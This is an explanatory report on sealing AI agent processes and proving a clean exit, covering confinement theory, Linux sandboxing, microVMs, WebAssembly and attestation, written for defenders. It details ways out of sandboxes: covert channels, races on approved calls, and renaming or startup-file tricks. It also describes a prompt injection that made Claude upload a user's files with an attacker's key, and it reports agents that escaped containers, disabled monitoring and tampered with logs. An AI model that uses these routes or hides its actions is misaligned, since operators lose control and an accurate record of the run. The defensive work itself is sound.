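# Sealed runtimes and clean-exit evidence for AI-driven processes

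## What do a sealed runtime and a clean exit mean?

A sealed runtime is an environment for running a program in which every path to the outside is either closed or passes through a component that records requests and can refuse them. Clean-exit evidence is the record that lets someone else check that a program run there has ended and left behind only the results it was allowed to leave. Both matter most when an AI model decides what the program does next, because nobody can then list in advance what the program will do by reading it.

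Neither phrase has a standard definition. Engineers already use "sealed" for several other things, and "clean exit" has a narrow meaning on Linux that has little to do with leaving nothing behind. The nearest established term is "sandbox". *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing and evaluating AI systems under bounded risk, with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. This covers simulations, robots and supervised real-world trials, and excludes only environments that lack a meaningful boundary or produce no evidence. A sealed runtime is stricter because its operator fixes it before the run and it has no unmediated way out. It can also be used for ordinary work as well as tests. Most of the concepts needed to describe one come from work on operating-system security in the early 1970s.

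### AI-driven processes

An AI-driven process is a running program in which an AI model chooses the next actions, together with every process that the program starts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a typical one works. A control loop waits for an event, such as a user's message. The software combines its stored instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to a language model. The model returns structured text. The software extracts tool calls (such as running a command or fetching a page) and their arguments from this text, then executes the calls. The results become available to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit.

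A patient reviewer can read a payroll program's code and list most of the database queries and system calls it can make. An agent loop's code contains a line that amounts to "execute whatever the model returned". If one of the agent's tools is a command shell, the list grows to everything a shell can do on that machine with those credentials. Reading the prompt in advance does not show which of these will happen, because that depends on text that arrives during the run, including web pages and files that strangers may have written. The difference between the two programs is large, though still one of degree, since a web browser also runs code that its makers never saw.

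The definition covers "every process that the program starts" because, as *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) points out, agents that use tools on their own are rarely single processes. They persist across sessions, connect to external services, and accumulate credentials, logs and files. People can limit what such an agent is able to do even if they can't predict its behavior.

### The confinement problem

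Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to limit a program in this way. A customer runs a service that someone else wrote and must give it data, but wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson wanted a method that would prevent an arbitrary program from leaking data, even if confinement also stopped the program from working. An agent loop with a shell is about as close to an arbitrary program as ordinary software gets.

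He noticed that when a service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but when it leaks data, there is generally no sign of it. Clean exits have the same problem. Finding nothing unusual on a machine after a run is only weak evidence that the run was harmless, because a successful leak can look the same.

Lampson's rule of total isolation is enough to guarantee confinement. It forbids a confined program from calling any other program, where a "call" is any transfer of control that the program causes. He rejects the rule as impractical because even an innocent request to the operating system is a call, and some innocent requests can leak information. He replaces it with transitivity, which requires that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. The operating system cannot be confined,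 so the customer has to trust it. For an AI-driven process, transitivity means that the seal has to cover the script the agent writes, the compiler it invokes and any second agent it hands work to.

Lampson lists seven ways a service could leak. It could:

- remember the data until its owner next calls it
- write to a permanent file in the owner's directory
- write to a temporary file that the owner can read
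- send the owner's process a message
- encode the data in the bill
- signal through file locks
- vary its load on the machine so that another program can measure the slowdown

He sorts these into storage channels, legitimate channels (the bill, which the owner must receive anyway) and covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication.

A program can leak data using only file locks. Suppose the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open for writing. The service opens or closes the file, and the owner's program then tries to open it. Whether the system refuses conveys one bit. Two more files act as clocks, one to signal "bit ready" and the other to signal "bit received", so the service can send a stream of any length without writing a byte into any file. Lampson counts locks as storage. *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a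 set of university slides by Shmatikov, puts them among covert channels, so the classification has changed over the years. The same slides gloss Lampson's legitimate channels as "declared outputs". This report uses the term in a similar sense, to mean the results that the operator allowed the run, in advance, to leave behind.

Lampson proposes masking for legitimate and covert channels, in which the caller determines everything the program puts into them. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the operating system slows the program down or adds spurious disk accesses until its load matches a pattern the customer specified. He concedes that this may add a lot of overhead and suggests accepting some leakage and limiting its rate as an alternative with less overhead.

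Two of his leaks concern how a run ends. In the temporary-file case, the service's owner reads the file before the service finishes and the system destroys the file, so a later inspection of the disk finds nothing. Evidence of a clean exit therefore has to include a record kept during the run, not just an inspection at the end. The service that remembers data and waits for a call is an early example of a different problem, in which something stays behind after the run and acts later.

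Lampson addresses information leaks. An AI-driven process can also do damage without leaking anything, by deleting a database table or placing an order, so its seal has to control the changes it makes outside the runtime as well as the messages it sends there.

### The mediator and the trusted computing base

Total isolation is impractical, so some paths have to stay open, and something has to guard them. The security literature calls this guard a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Whenever a program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the monitor checks that reference against a list of authorised references. The list can be pictured as a table with the programs down the side, the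 things they ask for along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then checks a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. However, programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always in force. The supervisor itself could not serve as the monitor either. With its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several successful break-ins had shown that it was not tamper-proof. Modern arrangements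 can fail in the same way. For example, a proxy that filters an agent's web traffic is not a reference monitor if name lookups bypass it.

In a sealed runtime, the mediator is the component, outside the process's reach, that allows or refuses each request to the outside and records it. Anderson's three requirements don't include recording, but a clean exit needs it, as the temporary file example shows.

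*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states a stricter version of the demand as a formal assumption. An agent acts on the system only through the requests that the mediator selects. Nothing else the agent does, through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes, changes the world or the inner state of a running tool. Each tool receives only the call's input, which is fixed when the call begins, and what happens during the call does not depend on what the agent computes in the meantime. These last conditions rule out a trick that a request-by-request check can miss, in which the agent gets an operation approved and then alters a shared file while the approved tool is still reading it. The assumption concerns how the system is organised, so it does not rely on a cooperative agent, but whoever builds a real runtime has to make it true.

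The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for anyone to believe the seal and the record of the run. "Trusted" here means that the seal and the record depend on it, whether or not it deserves trust. If an operating system enforces the seal, the base includes that operating system. Hardware can make the base smaller. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026), a formal study of attestation, describes a base that typically consists of only hardware and firmware, without the operating system or applications. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what software an environment started with. A confidential VM, which often comes with attestation, is a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host that runs it.

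### Other things called "sealed"

Sealed storage holds data that only a measured system can read. Measuring a system means taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it started with. The hardware releases the key to the data only if that fingerprint matches the expected one. The seal applies to the data and gives no information about what the system does after reading it.

In processor design, a capability is an unforgeable token that gives a program authority over something, such as a range of memory. Some processors let software seal a capability. In the machine that Rousseau and colleagues formalise, a program holding a sealed entry capability cannot read or alter what it points to. The program can only jump to it, which gives the code there access to its own private memory. Here the seal separates pieces of software that share a machine.

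*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) adds another use of "sealed". It keeps passwords and access keys in a local broker, which carries out narrowly defined operations for an agent without giving it those credentials. This broker, a mediator for secrets, would fit well inside a sealed runtime. But an agent could use it, or sealed storage, or sealed capabilities, and still have an open internet connection, whereas calling a runtime sealed is a claim about the whole environment and every path out of it.

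### When an exit is clean

Let *C* be the set of changes outside the runtime that are attributable to the run, *D* the declared output, and *L* the set of live carriers after the run has ended. The exit is clean when

*C* ⊆ *D* and *L* = ∅.

Any change in *C* that is not in *D* is a side effect. A carrier is anything that can still act for the run after it ends. The term comes from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which applies it to any object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority. Examples in the paper include child processes, delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, reservations, retry records and webhooks (standing instructions for one online service to call another when something happens).

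Suppose an operator asks an agent for a sales summary and declares one output, a file called summary.pdf in a results folder.

| What the run left | *C* ⊆ *D*? | *L* empty? | Clean? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| summary.pdf only | yes | yes | yes |
| nothing at all | yes | yes | yes |
| summary.pdf and an altered row in the sales database | no | yes | no |
| summary.pdf, with the agent's access token still valid | yes | no | no |
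| summary.pdf and an undeclared job on another server that will email it tomorrow | no | no | no |

The run that produced nothing failed at its task but still exited cleanly. Two conditions are needed because of the token. The operator issued it before the run began, so the run didn't create it, and comparing the outside world before and after the run would not reveal it. The operator must also declare *D* before the run, because an operator who can extend *D* afterwards can make any collection of changes count as output.

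Whether an exit is clean depends heavily on which changes are "attributable" to the run. Other programs write to the same sales database while the agent works, so comparing the database before and after the run picks up their changes along with the agent's. Attributing all of these changes to the run would make almost every exit on a shared system dirty, but ignoring changes of unknown origin would hide the ones that matter. One solution is to give each run its own identity, build *C* from the mediator's record of requests, and use the before-and-after comparison to check that record.

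A case from Zhu and Wang shows that carriers need attribution too. A remote worker program serves two independent grants of authority, A and B. Work under A has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then successfully cancels the task, revokes the token that started it, and detects that the local process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, and the worker can still turn the reservation into a real transaction. Killing the worker would destroy legitimate work under B, but leaving it running could let it keep using A's authority while appearing to act under B's. The controller can respond correctly only if it can trace each of the worker's obligations to the grant it came from.

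Nobody can inspect the whole world for changes and carriers, so a check covers a list of places and services called the coverage manifest. If *C*ₘ and *L*ₘ are the changes and carriers within that list, a check can establish at most that *C*ₘ ⊆ *D* and *L*ₘ = ∅. The exit record, the signed collection of clean-exit evidence for one run, covers only what is in its manifest, so a clean result from a short manifest is easy to get and establishes little.

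### Stopped, completed, nothing left behind

People who say that an agent "finished cleanly" may mean that the process stopped, that it completed the task, or that it left nothing behind. Each claim needs its own evidence. According to Zhu and Wang, an observed process exit establishes that one process terminated, but not whether authority had already escaped into remote tasks, credentials, triggers or queues.

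*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a method for checking completion called evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, a trusted contract lists the answers that the task requires, the entities and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. During the run, trusted software files a receipt for each tool call. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate that ties every required answer to particular receipts and names the calculation used to get the answer from them. A deterministic program then checks that every required answer is present; that each receipt exists, records a successful call and has the right scope; and that repeating the calculation gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

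Liu first tested this on 36 held-out synthetic tasks with eight planted faults each, which made 288 cases in which stopping would have been wrong. The method accepted none of them. A stopping check taken from an existing code repository accepted 252, the same number as taking the agent's word that it was done. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the full record of the run, accepted 56 and also blocked 18 of the 36 sound completions, though a newer model might do better. In a second study, where agents could continue working after a refusal, the method allowed 0 premature stops in 66 trials, against 40 for the existing controller, and supported completions did not fall (97 of 132, against 92). The method used about 4,650 more tokens per trial than the controller. The zeros somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Liu designed the faults to match the obligations that the certificate covers,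 as the paper acknowledges.

Even a perfect score here would not establish the third claim. Liu expressly excludes effects, external truth and safety from the certificate, and the synthetic tools in the second study only recorded intended changes in memory. An agent could supply correct receipts for every figure in the sales summary while its token was still valid and its scheduled job was still waiting on another server. A process can also exit cleanly without completing its task, as in the run that produced no summary.

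An exit code, the number a process returns when it ends, does not support any of the three claims on its own. The program's own code sets the number, so a zero is only the program's report that its task succeeded, and it gives no information about tokens or changed records. Receiving an exit code shows only that one process has ended. Other processes that it started may still be running.

The Linux meaning of "clean exit" is based on this number. According to manual text in a patch from CentOS, systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, counts an exit as clean if the exit code is 0 or another code the administrator has added, or if one of four signals terminated the process. The patch documents that the rule differs for one type of service. One of the four signals is SIGTERM, the ordinary request to terminate. The rule helps systemd decide whether to restart a service,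 and it works well enough for that. But an exit can count as clean even when an administrator terminates the service halfway through a transfer, with its credentials still live.

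## How does software seal a process off?

A process can calculate and change its own memory, but to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to make a system call. This is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel usually checks the request against the permissions of the person who started the process, so an agent that a developer starts on a laptop can read the developer's private keys and contact any website. To seal the agent off, the operator removes all this inherited access and gives back only what the task needs.

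### Building a sealed runtime in order

The operator first fixes what will run and records a cryptographic hash of the program image (the program's files and libraries) and of each input. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. It identifies one exact version, unlike a label such as "latest", which can refer to different files on different days. Operators can't hash a model that a provider runs on its own servers, so for many agents they can fix the software around the model but not the model.

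Next, the operator removes every device and network path. Starting from nothing is easier than listing everything to forbid. *GlucoAgent* (2026) presents a glucose-forecasting system that runs each program in a container made with bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing tool. The container has no network access, and its filesystem holds only a read-only case file, a private scratch directory, a fixed version of Python with some numerical libraries, and basic system files. The developers' source code, their credentials and the correct answers are absent, so the system needs no rule to stop programs from reading them.

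The operator then adds back the paths that the task needs, each through a mediator. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes an unusually strict version. Its agent runs in a "cell" that can load system libraries, read its own private key, run the agent's own program and connect to a broker, but can do almost nothing else. The cell cannot read its own working directory. Every request to the AI model goes through the broker, and so does every file read and write, which the broker records. Direct reads would be faster, but then the broker could not check or record reads of sensitive files.

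Software can keep real credentials outside the sealed process. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that gives a command a placeholder instead of the real password or key. A proxy swaps in the real value when the command sends a request to an allowed host. The command can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere, but it can still use it for anything that host permits.

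Software also limits the time and resources a process can use. *GlucoAgent* gives each program 8 seconds, 512 MiB of address space, 64 open files and at most 1 MiB per file it writes. The time limit ensures that the run ends, so that there is an exit to check. The other limits stop the program from exhausting the machine, which may also be running the mediator.

Finally, the operator makes the policy unchangeable before the program's first instruction runs. The timing matters as much as the policy's content. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes cases in which Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a command that an attacker had put in those settings could run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed this by waiting to read the settings until the user accepts.

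### Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp

On Linux, three kernel features provide much of this isolation. One is the namespace, which gives a process its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the list of running processes, the directory tree or the network interfaces. A process in a new, empty network namespace can't reach the internet because that namespace has no connection to it.

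Landlock lets a process give up access it already has. The process names the kinds of action it wants the kernel to control, such as writing files or opening TCP connections (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The kernel then denies all of those actions except where a rule allows one for a particular directory or port. After applying the policy, the process can add restrictions but never remove any, and every process it starts inherits them. This inheritance suits agents well, since an agent may start a compiler that starts several other programs. Landlock also needs no administrator rights.

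Landlock's fourth version added rules for TCP ports, the tenth added rules for UDP, and the twelfth covers Linux capabilities (individual administrator privileges) and the use of new namespaces. Salaün recommends that an application check which version the kernel supports and apply whatever it can. This is sensible for an ordinary application, which is better off with some protection than none, but it would be dangerous in a sealed runtime, because a policy that closes a path on one machine could silently leave it open on another with an older kernel. A sealed runtime should not start if the kernel can't enforce the whole policy.

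The kernel checks permission to read or write a file when a process opens it, and Salaün notes that it does not repeat the check at each later read or write. If a launcher opens a sensitive file and passes it to the agent still open, Landlock won't remove the agent's access.

Seccomp filters the system calls a process makes. The filter can check which call is being made and the numbers passed with it, but it can't follow a pointer into memory to read, for example, the name of a file being opened. Seccomp therefore works well for blanket bans, such as forbidding a process to load kernel modules, but poorly for decisions that depend on names.

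*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a sandbox profile applied to each command matches paths and operations, not which file is behind a path or why the command is accessing it. If the profile forbids reading a login file but allows renaming it, a command can move the file into a writable folder and read it there. An existing hard link (a second name for the same file) has the same effect. The profile therefore has to forbid creating, renaming and removing each protected path and its parent folders, including paths that do not exist yet. A command can also write a startup file that the user's shell will later run outside the sandbox. If the folder is writable, the path rules allow this, even though the file carries instructions out of the sandbox.

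### A specification in four clauses

A seal is easier to check when someone has written down exactly what it should guarantee. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, do this for a sandbox in which they train agents that work through a command line. Let *P* be the process that runs an agent's command, together with all its descendants. Let *W* be the working directory for the task, *R* a fixed list of read-only system paths and *T* a time limit. The specification is

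writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*,  reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*,  net(*P*) = ∅,  wall(*P*) ≤ *T*,

where net(*P*) is the process's network access and wall(*P*) is the time it takes by the clock on the wall.

| Clause | What enforces it |
| --- | --- |
| The process writes only inside *W* | A Landlock rule that grants read and write rights on *W* alone |
| It reads only *W* and the listed paths | Landlock rules that grant read and execute rights on each path in *R* |
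| It has no network | A new network namespace, which an ordinary user can create inside a new user namespace |
| It ends by time *T* | A watchdog in the parent process, which kills the whole session when the time expires |

The launcher creates the namespaces and starts a child process. The child sets the NO_NEW_PRIVS flag, which stops it from gaining privileges by running a program that grants them. Landlock requires ordinary users to set this flag. The child then installs the Landlock rules and moves to *W* before running the agent's command. A separate filter rejects commands that look like mass deletion or a "fork bomb" (a program that endlessly copies itself), since these could do damage even inside *W*.

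The published rules leave some gaps in the four clauses. Without those gaps, checking files after a run would be simple, because every file the run had changed would be in one directory. The rules list rights to write, create and remove files but no right to truncate them, and Salaün points out that truncating a file does not require Landlock's write permission. As printed, the rules would therefore let a command empty a file outside *W* if the user's ordinary permissions allowed it. An empty network namespace also doesn't block sockets that appear as files, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Landlock's ninth version added a right for these sockets, but the published list doesn't include it. A command could perhaps use such a socket to get an unconfined program to act on its behalf.

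The time limit has a different weakness because it relies on the parent process. A descendant that moves into its own session may escape a signal sent to the original session. All of these gaps have known fixes, and Su and Wen built the sandbox to train a model, where the danger is mostly accidents. But the example shows that a short, correct specification can be stronger than the rules meant to implement it.

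### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a tool for developers' own machines, where agents run many short commands and administrator rights are often unavailable. Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so reliably. The operator knows before the run which directories the program may write to, which ports it may use and which system calls to ban, so Sandlock gives those rules to the kernel. Other decisions depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the process and passes the call to a supervisor outside it, which acts as the mediator. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call.

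The supervisor has to guard against a race, in which a program changes a request after the supervisor has approved it. Suppose a program asks to connect to an address stored in its own memory. If the supervisor reads the address, approves it and lets the call continue, the kernel then reads the address again, and another thread of the program can replace it with a forbidden one between the two readings. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself using a duplicate of the program's socket, so the kernel never rereads the program's version. When the supervisor has to inspect a new program's arguments before the program starts, it first freezes every process that could alter them.

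Sandlock applies its restrictions in a fixed order, and the confined process waits until the supervisor is attached before loading any of the user's code. The surrounding application can tighten the policy later, for example by cutting off the network once an agent has installed packages and starts running tests. The seal can still be fixed in advance, as long as changes during the run can only tighten it. Sandlock can also capture a program's file changes and discard them afterwards.

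On a modest workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup of a simple command, bringing the total to about 6, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long. The Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. Mediation adds more overhead when the supervisor has to handle every message. A small network round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this hardly matters to an agent that waits 0.1 to 10 seconds for each model reply.

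The evidence on security is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted host, and all ten gave the right result. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but nobody was trying to break out. The paper also excludes flaws in the kernel, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources. The system's limits on memory and process count depend on the supervisor's own counting, which Wang and Zheng concede is weaker against a hostile program than the kernel's built-in accounting. They recommend a microVM instead for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

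### Separate kernels and WebAssembly

With all the methods described so far, the agent still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, which is a very large program. A flaw in any system call that the policy permits could let the agent out. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and carries out most of the agent's system calls itself, making a smaller set of requests to the host. An attacker would usually have to get through both kernels. System calls are slower under gVisor, and some programs don't work properly.

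Amazon's Firecracker runs a microVM, a virtual machine with only a few simple devices. The agent gets its own full Linux kernel, and it stays inside the virtual machine even if it takes complete control of that kernel. The processor's virtualisation features keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's, with help from KVM, the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines. The seal depends on KVM and on the code that imitates a disk and a network card, which together are much smaller than the whole set of Linux system calls. The host can still read the virtual machine's memory unless the virtual machine is a confidential VM.

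WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. Each program, called a module, has its own block of memory and can call only those outside functions that it lists as imports and that the host chooses to supply. WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so a module can do these things only if the host supplies a function that does them.

The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, except for WebAssembly. Its times come from *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) and cover complete calls to small modules on an Apple computer. Wang and Zheng describe a benchmark only for Sandlock and Docker, so their other figures are best treated as approximate.

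| Boundary | Shared with the host | What the seal depends on | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlock and seccomp (Sandlock) | Kernel, and the files the policy allows | Host kernel, Sandlock's supervisor | about 6 ms |
| Namespaces and seccomp (bubblewrap, Firejail) | Kernel, and any mounted folders | Host kernel, the launcher's settings | about 30 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | Kernel, and any mounted folders | Host kernel, the container software and its settings | about 300 ms |
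| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, through fewer calls | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | about 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor, KVM and imitated devices | Processor, KVM, Firecracker | about 100 ms |
| WebAssembly | A host process and the functions it supplies | WebAssembly runtime, the supplied functions | 0.3 to 0.4 ms per call; about 5.5 ms if not compiled in advance |

Start-up time matters most for an agent that gets a new sandbox for every command. If one sandbox lasts for a whole run, a third of a second at the start is trivial, and the operator can choose a sandbox based on how well it seals the process off.

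### Proving in advance that a program cannot act

All of these boundaries stop a program when it tries something forbidden. Another approach is to establish before the run that the program has no way to try. McCann does this for the steps of AI workflows. Each step is a WebAssembly module that takes some input and returns a list of directives, which describe actions such as "call this model" or "send this web request". The module does not perform these actions itself. A separate interpreter, which serves as the mediator, checks each directive against the rules, carries it out and records it.

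McCann's earlier system searched a module's code for connections to anything that could reach the outside. This catches careless authors but does not reliably stop hostile ones. A program can assemble the name of a forbidden function from fragments of text while it runs, and no analysis can decide for every program whether it will do this. WebAssembly makes the check much easier because a module has to list its imports. The checker compares that list with a whitelist of functions that only handle data or write directives, and doesn't need to analyze the rest of the code. The whitelist excludes WASI, the standard set of functions that give modules access to files and networks.

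A certifier then signs a 1,347-byte certificate containing hashes of the module and the classified import list. Before a module runs for the first time, a gate verifies the signature, recomputes both hashes, extracts the imports from the module again and checks them against the current whitelist. These checks took about 50 microseconds according to the paper's detailed results, but 39 to 42 according to its abstract. A changed module has a different hash, so it no longer matches its old certificate.

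The result depends on a trusted computing base of five parts: the WebAssembly runtime, the supplied functions, the whitelist, the gate and the interpreter. People currently review the supplied functions by hand, so their judgement matters. The gate counts one of McCann's example modules as pure even though it imports a function that writes log messages. If an outsider can read the log, the module can use it to pass information, much like the files in Lampson's list of leaks. McCann also states that purity doesn't guarantee availability or confidentiality. A pure module can run forever unless something limits it, and it can put a secret into the address of a web request that the interpreter sends for it.

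Software fault isolation makes a narrower promise, that a program will never touch memory outside its own region. It works on ordinary machine code, so programs run nearly as fast as usual. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, examined a system called LFI, which gives each program a 4 GiB region and accepts only machine instructions on a whitelist. One register permanently holds the region's starting address *b*, whose last 32 bits are zero. A program that wants to use an arbitrary number *n* as a memory address first has to pass it through an instruction that computes

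address = *b* + (*n* mod 2³²).

Since 2³² bytes is 4 GiB, the result is inside the region for any *n*. Unmapped memory on both sides of the region catches operations that extend slightly past its edges.

The proof considers one instruction at a time. It assumes that the registers satisfy a set of conditions, such as the first register holding *b*. It shows that the instruction can't successfully read or write outside the region, and that afterwards either the program has stopped or the conditions still hold. If this is true of every allowed instruction, it follows by induction for any sequence of them. Sotoudeh and Yedidia went through all 2³² possible instruction codes, picked out those that LFI accepts and checked each with an automated solver and a formal model of the ARM64 processor. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two versions.

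They found errors in the written specification but no bugs in the checker, which is reassuring because earlier versions of LFI had such bugs. The proof doesn't cover LFI's runtime, the trusted software that carries out a program's requests to use the network or the screen.

These methods suit small tools. A module that parses dates or adds up invoices needs only some input and a place to put its answer, so it still works without any other powers. A general coding agent needs a shell, compilers, package managers and version control, and few of these come as WebAssembly modules with harmless imports. An operator could compile a Python interpreter to WebAssembly and run the agent's scripts inside it, where they would have no more power than the interpreter. But a proof about the module doesn't show whether the mediator should let the agent install a package or update a repository. Operators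 can sensibly use certified modules for individual tools inside a runtime sealed by some other boundary.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic uses several of these boundaries in its products, partly because asking people for permission had worked badly. Claude Code users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a filesystem that lasts only for the session. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, where Anthropic sandboxes commands with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt, Apple's equivalent, on macOS. Sandboxed commands can read files and write inside the project folder, and have no network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission requests by 84%. However, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides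 whether to enforce it for each command, and a tired user or a persuasive malicious prompt can cause a command to run without it. The sandbox is still useful, but it isn't a sealed runtime if sealing means that nobody can change the restrictions after the start.

Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, came closer. Its first version ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. On the host, the agent could see only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received a token with narrower permissions that Anthropic could revoke separately. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

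Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting had made the whole product unusable. It also moved out local tool servers, the programs on the user's computer that offer the agent extra tools. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, which is plausible for that code. But the seal no longer covers the loop or the tool servers, so an exit record would have to account for them separately.

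The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies install to monitor their employees' computers. From the host, Cowork looked like one opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Stronger isolation therefore makes clean-exit evidence harder to check from outside, because an observer can see less and the operator has to rely more on records that the runtime was designed to produce.

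### How far an allowed service reaches

Almost every AI-driven process needs an open path to its model, unless the model runs inside the runtime. Most also need paths to other services, such as a package registry, a code host or a company database. Operators usually permit these paths by listing domain names, but a listed domain is not necessarily harmless.

Cowork's list of allowed domains included api.anthropic.com, because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could exploit this by putting a file in the user's folder that contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude would follow the instructions, read other files in the folder and upload them through Anthropic's file service using the attacker's key. The proxy let the data through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic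 concluded that an entry on the list is better thought of as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function the domain offers.

If *A* is the set of allowed services and reach(*a*) is everything that a request to service *a* can read or change, then a run with working directory *W* can affect

*W* ∪ ⋃ reach(*a*), for all *a* in *A*.

An agent that can reach a service can also reach anything it can make that service contact. A code host may start a build on another machine when an agent submits a change, and a web service may fetch any address that a request mentions. This is Lampson's rule of transitivity applied to the internet. An agent can also send a secret to a service that only answers questions by including it in a question.

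The operator can shrink reach(*a*) by checking more than a request's destination. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the company's service only if they carry the session's token, so a key planted by an attacker no longer works. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's. A mediator ought to be out of the agent's reach, but an agent with full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with this proxy.

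Sandlock can restrict web requests by method, host and path, for instance to let an agent download packages but not publish them. For encrypted traffic, the confined program has to accept a certificate from Sandlock so that its proxy can read the requests. Without that certificate, Sandlock can check only the address and port, and Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a legitimate one.

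Each service on the list also makes a clean exit harder to show. A check of *W* and the host machine could cover nearly everything if the process had no network access. If a code host and a database are allowed, the coverage manifest must also include both services and anything they can trigger, and the operator may have no right to inspect some of it.

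## What do hardware isolation and attestation add?

In most of the arrangements described so far, the mediator runs on the same machine as the AI-driven process, and that machine's operating system keeps the two apart. An agent that exploits a flaw to take control of the operating system also gains control of the mediator. It can then switch off the rules, use the real credentials and edit the log to make the run look harmless. The machine's owner could do the same without exploiting a flaw.

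*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites reviews of incidents in which agents escaped from processes, containers and virtual machines. Follow-up audits found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. For clean-exit evidence, the tampering is a worse problem than the escape, because an operator who learns of an escape needs an accurate log to work out what the agent did next.

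Hardware isolation can protect the mediator and its log from the host. Attestation lets someone on another machine check that the operator has set up this isolation.

### Confidential VMs

A confidential VM keeps its memory private even from the host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the available platforms. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect whole virtual machines. Intel SGX protects an enclave, which is a region inside a single process, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to a graphics processor.

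In Arm CCA, the hypervisor still allocates memory and schedules virtual machines, but trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls which memory belongs to which confidential VM, so the seal no longer depends on the hypervisor. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the RMM at about 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor at about 300,000.

Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud operator can still throttle a confidential virtual machine, refuse to run it or terminate it. If the isolation holds, the operator can't forge an exit record, but can end the run before the software inside produces one.

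Hardware isolation also protects only what stays inside the isolated environment. Many agents use a model that runs on a graphics processor, where working data can remain after a run unless the hardware protects that processor too. Forough and colleagues give the example of LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer of a shared graphics processor reconstruct another customer's whole conversation from data left in memory.

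### How attestation works

Someone who is about to send a password to a confidential VM has to know that it is one, and that it runs the expected software. On Arm CCA the check goes like this:

1. The firmware computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial state, including its kernel and the kernel's start-up arguments. This hash is the initial measurement.
2. The verifier, the person or program that wants assurance, sends the virtual machine a new random number as a challenge.
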